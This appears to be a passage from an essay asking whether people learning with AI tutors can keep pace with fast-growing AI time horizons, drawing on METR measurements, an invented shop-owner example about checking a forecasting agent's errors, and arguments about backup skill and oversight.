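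In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

Suppose a person and an AI start with the same reach, meaning the length of task each completes half the time. The table shows how many times longer the AI's reach becomes.

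| Growth in the person's reach | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the AI's reach is ten times hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 102 | 1,024 | 12 months |
| 10 percent a year | 9 | 84 | 769 | 12.5 months |
| Doubles every year | 5 | 25 | 128 | 17 months |
| Doubles every six months, with a perfect tutor | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 30 months |

The perfect tutor helps enormously, but the gap still grows. To keep pace, the person would have to become ten times as capable every year. Even doubling every year is far beyond what any tutoring trial has found, and nobody could do it for long, since human skill probably has a ceiling like the one in the toy model.

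Whether the gap narrows depends as much on how fast the AI improves as on how fast the learner does. METR earlier estimated that AI's reach doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, a learner with the perfect tutor would have narrowed the gap, because her reach would have grown fourfold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put AI's growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. By November, growth had not slowed.

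### Is a longer horizon the same as more skill?

A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect a small or a large gain in skill. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

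The idea of a person's reach also fits the scale poorly, because the scale measures tasks in human time. A shop owner who learns to forecast in one hour instead of two has made the same task shorter, rather than moving on to longer tasks. If everyone METR timed became twice as fast, every AI's horizon would halve, so the arithmetic in the table works best when "reach doubles" means "works twice as fast". That definition leaves out the quality of the work.

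In a note on its method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 hours to more than 20. The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times that could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Even if the doubling time were 10 percent longer, the horizon would still grow about eightfold a year.

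Extending the table much beyond three years would be unreliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and all four matched the past equally well but gave different forecasts. With steady exponential growth, AI would reach a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033. With accelerating growth, that could happen as early as mid-2028.

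A more serious objection is that AI ability is uneven. METR found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. Even among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A person could be well behind the AI on the first group and well ahead on the second.

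AI also seems to lag on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

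AI's uneven abilities across fields may only delay the problem. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. If every field's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter would be only 19 to 24 months behind.

AI may not be improving that fast at real work, however. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents inside OpenAI, working without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with forecasts based on benchmarks. One extrapolation estimated that in September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. That is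 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for work inside the company, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

That comparison is partly between different models. When Naam matched the models, the extrapolation was 33 times too high. Some of the tasks employees set may also have been impossible for anyone. But Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. If so, a learner would have a better chance of keeping up in messy everyday work than the table suggests. However, nobody has measured people and AI on the same messy work over time.

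### Tasks with a best possible result

In tic-tac-toe, learning closes the gap between people and AI for good. An adult who has learned the game will never lose to any AI, however advanced, because the best possible result against good play is a draw.

Much ordinary work has something like a ceiling on performance. A cash forecast can at best be exactly right, and luck limits how close it can get. Suppose the agent's forecasts improve from 90 to 93 out of 100 in a year, while the owner's improve from 60 to 80. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 13. She only had to learn at an ordinary speed to narrow it, because the agent had little room left to improve.

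Open-ended work has no such limit, because a better program, drug or proof is nearly always possible. METR's scale also has no maximum. Whether learning can narrow the gap therefore depends a good deal on the task. On tasks where it can, a person's skill adds least to what the AI already does, which is a reason to consider supervision of the AI separately.

### The cyborg horse

The arithmetic covers only ordinary learning. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that drugs, genetics or brain implants could raise people's abilities much faster.

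They compare an enhanced human to a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racecar is possible in principle, but it would arrive long after the racecar, even if its builders had started twenty years before the first mass-market car. They argue that human enhancement is similarly at an early stage, and that its methods are much more constrained than those for improving AI.

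Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even brain-computer interfaces, which they consider the most tempting case, would let people keep up with AI. A screen can already deliver words faster than a person can understand them. To do better, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to existing thoughts and skills, and scientists don't yet know how the brain stores these. Keyboards and steering wheels are similarly hard to improve on for output. And if an implant did let someone control ten computers at once, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. They also worry that a partial understanding of how brains store knowledge might help AI researchers first.

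If this argument is right about implants, it applies even more strongly to a tutor. But it concerns keeping pace with "unrestrained" AI progress and competing with a superintelligence, so several replies are still possible.

One way to narrow the gap is to slow AI down. In the table, a learner whose reach doubled every year would gain fourfold on an AI that stopped improving for two years. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to AI research. They also favour human enhancement, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger from superintelligence even if they could never match it.

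Another reply is that a person can direct an AI, whereas a horse can't drive a car. The owner benefits from her agent's speed without having to match it. This reply works only while she can tell whether the agent is doing what she wants.

Learning can be worthwhile even if it doesn't narrow the gap. In *Learning is Augmentation*, Chandar argues that teaching people with AI is a good investment in almost any future. If AI disappoints, better-taught workers still produce more. If AI takes over many jobs, people who learn quickly can move to others. If machines one day do most of the work, knowledge is still good in itself. He also doubts that companies can build AI that helps workers but can't replace them, since new models tend to be better at nearly everything.

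He is optimistic about speed mostly because he learned in a week what he thinks would normally have taken months. He was an unusually motivated student, and the randomized trials have found much smaller gains. The argument that learning is worthwhile in most futures still holds, but it is no reason to expect the gap in unaided performance to shrink.

### Does checking take less skill than doing?

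If checking an AI's work takes much less skill than doing it, people can stay in charge of systems far more skilled than they are. Some work is clearly like this. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A computer can check a proof written in Lean even if nobody understands it. The shop owner can check in a minute that her agent added up the bills correctly.

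She can't find a missing bill that way, because a forecast that leaves out the tax still adds up. To notice the omission, she has to know what a complete list of bills includes, which is most of the skill of making one.

Programming studies suggest that checking code takes much the same understanding as writing it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people found more of the errors in code they had written than in code they had never seen. Developers who learned with an AI also did worse on questions about finding faults than those who learned without one. But people may be able to gain this understanding without writing all the code themselves. Sankaranarayanan's novices who had to explain the AI's code could later repair their programs almost as often as those who had worked without AI. This is the most useful result for a skill-building agent, though the repair task tested the same idea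 the novices had already explained.

The skill needed to check AI's work also changes as AI improves. In 2023 the chat program in the Turkish experiment made many mistakes that a student could have caught by redoing a sum. METR expects that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. That could affect the shop owner, who in this invented example spends ten minutes checking each forecast.

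| Agent's errors per 100 forecasts | Share she catches | Errors that get through | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, mostly obvious | 80% | 2 | 2 hours |
| 3, some subtle | 50% | 1.5 | 11 hours |
| 1, usually subtle | 30% | 0.7 | 56 hours |

Her forecasts improve from row to row, so she has no reason to complain about the agent. But she catches a shrinking share of its mistakes, and each one she catches takes far more of her time. If she had learned enough to catch 80 percent of the subtle errors too, 0.2 errors per 100 forecasts would get through instead of 0.7. At twelve forecasts a year, she would avoid about one bad forecast every 17 years. A bank that ran 100,000 such forecasts a year would avoid 500.

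The value of being able to check the AI's work therefore depends heavily on how many decisions the AI makes and how bad a mistake would be. The skill may not be worth learning for one small shop with a reliable agent, but it probably is for a hospital. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98 percent of the time.

The amount of work to check grows as well. If checking takes a tenth of the time that doing the work would, a 27-hour job needs 2.7 hours of checking. After a year of tenfold growth, the agent could hand over a 270-hour job that needs 27 hours of checking. Few people will spend that long, so most will have to check samples, and deciding where to look becomes a skill. An agent could teach this skill by showing its user where it has made mistakes before, or by sometimes giving her a forecast that contains an error and is clearly labelled as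 practice.

Directing an AI takes another skill, knowing what is worth doing. At OpenAI, whose researchers use coding agents all day, people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). METR found models weakest at this kind of judgment, though they are improving at it too. The owner has one lasting advantage, because the agent can't know better than she does whether she wants a second shop, though it may well be better at working out whether she can afford one.

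Learning is more likely to give people enough skill to check an AI's work than to help them match the AI, because a checker only needs to notice mistakes. But the skill required keeps rising, and someone who learns to check this year's agent may not be able to check next year's.

### Who gains from a tool that teaches

Teaching tools could narrow or widen the differences between people. In the Taiwanese Python course, beginners gained most from personalized problems, while in Sierra Leone the strongest pupils gained most from lessons with Gemini. Two pupils there who started two standard deviations apart, one above average and one below, would have ended about 2.4 apart.

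These trials gave everyone in the classes some reason to take part. When use is voluntary, the people who learn from AI tend to be those already inclined to learn. Most pupils in Tennessee ignored Khanmigo, and people who enjoy hard thinking gained more from having to decide first. Users in countries better prepared for AI more often asked it to help them understand its output. A personal agent that teaches only on request would probably be most helpful to users who are already keen to learn.

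Chandar describes an earlier change in the opposite direction. In 1910 fewer than 10 percent of young Americans finished secondary school. By 1940, 73 percent of those aged 14 to 17 were enrolled, and he credits this with rapid growth in productivity and lower inequality over the following decades. Cheap books had existed for centuries without producing that result, because people also needed schools, teachers and years set aside for study.

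An AI tutor that anyone can open is more like a cheap book than a school. If so, the gap between learners and non-learners would narrow mainly where a school, employer or public programme gave everyone time and a reason to use it. The comparison is loose because a book doesn't respond to mistakes, but the evidence from Khanmigo suggests the same conclusion.

### What slower growth is worth

Learning can delay AI's lead over people even if it can't prevent it. In the table, a person whose reach doubled every year would fall ten times behind AI five months later than someone who learned nothing, and the perfect tutor would add 18 months. With a more realistic gain of 10 percent a year, the delay would be about two weeks. Learning therefore does very little to delay AI's lead in general.

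The time could matter more for supervision, because each extra year in which people can catch an AI's serious mistakes gives them another year to correct them. But that time may be short. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Progress after that would depend much less on human speed, and the skills needed to check AI research might change faster than anyone could teach them.

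People also need skill to fall back on when the AI fails, and for this purpose the size of the gap hardly matters. If the owner's agent is out of action for a fortnight, she needs to forecast well enough to pay her staff and suppliers. A score of 70 out of 100 might be enough, and it would be just as useful whether the agent scores 90 or 99. Building this backup skill is therefore a realistic aim for a skill-building agent, because the user only has to reach a fixed level and stay there.

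People with some skill can also make better choices about what to hand over to an agent. An owner who has made her own forecasts knows roughly what she is giving up, and can tell a good reason for trusting the agent from a sales pitch. Skill also helps people take part in public decisions about AI. OpenAI argues that people everywhere need to understand where advanced AI is heading so that they can have a meaningful voice in how it develops, but publishing more information helps only those who can follow it.

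Finally, people value being good at things, and no improvement in AI takes this away. Computers have beaten the best chess players for two decades, but people still study the game, and Go players still study theirs despite their remaining errors. This reason doesn't apply to every skill, though. The owner may take pride in knowing her customers and none in matching payments to invoices, so it depends more than the other reasons on what she cares about.

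### What narrowing would look like

To show that the gap between AI and people working without it had narrowed, researchers would have to test the same people at least a year apart, on new tasks each time, and give those tasks to the best AI available on each date. The people's scores would have to rise by more than the AI's. If both tests used the same AI model, a smaller gap would show only that people had improved. The tests would also have to be too hard for the newest AI to get a perfect score. Otherwise, people could seem to catch up even while the AI pulled further ahead on harder work.

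For the gap in checking to narrow, people would have to catch a larger share of the serious errors that each year's new agent makes on its own. Planted errors are easier to arrange but may be easier to spot. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, since someone who rejected every forecast would catch every error.

A trial could test whether a teaching agent narrows the skill gap between people by giving one to randomly chosen participants and comparing the spread of unaided scores in the two groups a year later. A smaller spread among participants with the agent would be good news only if the weakest had improved, since it could also mean that the best had got worse.
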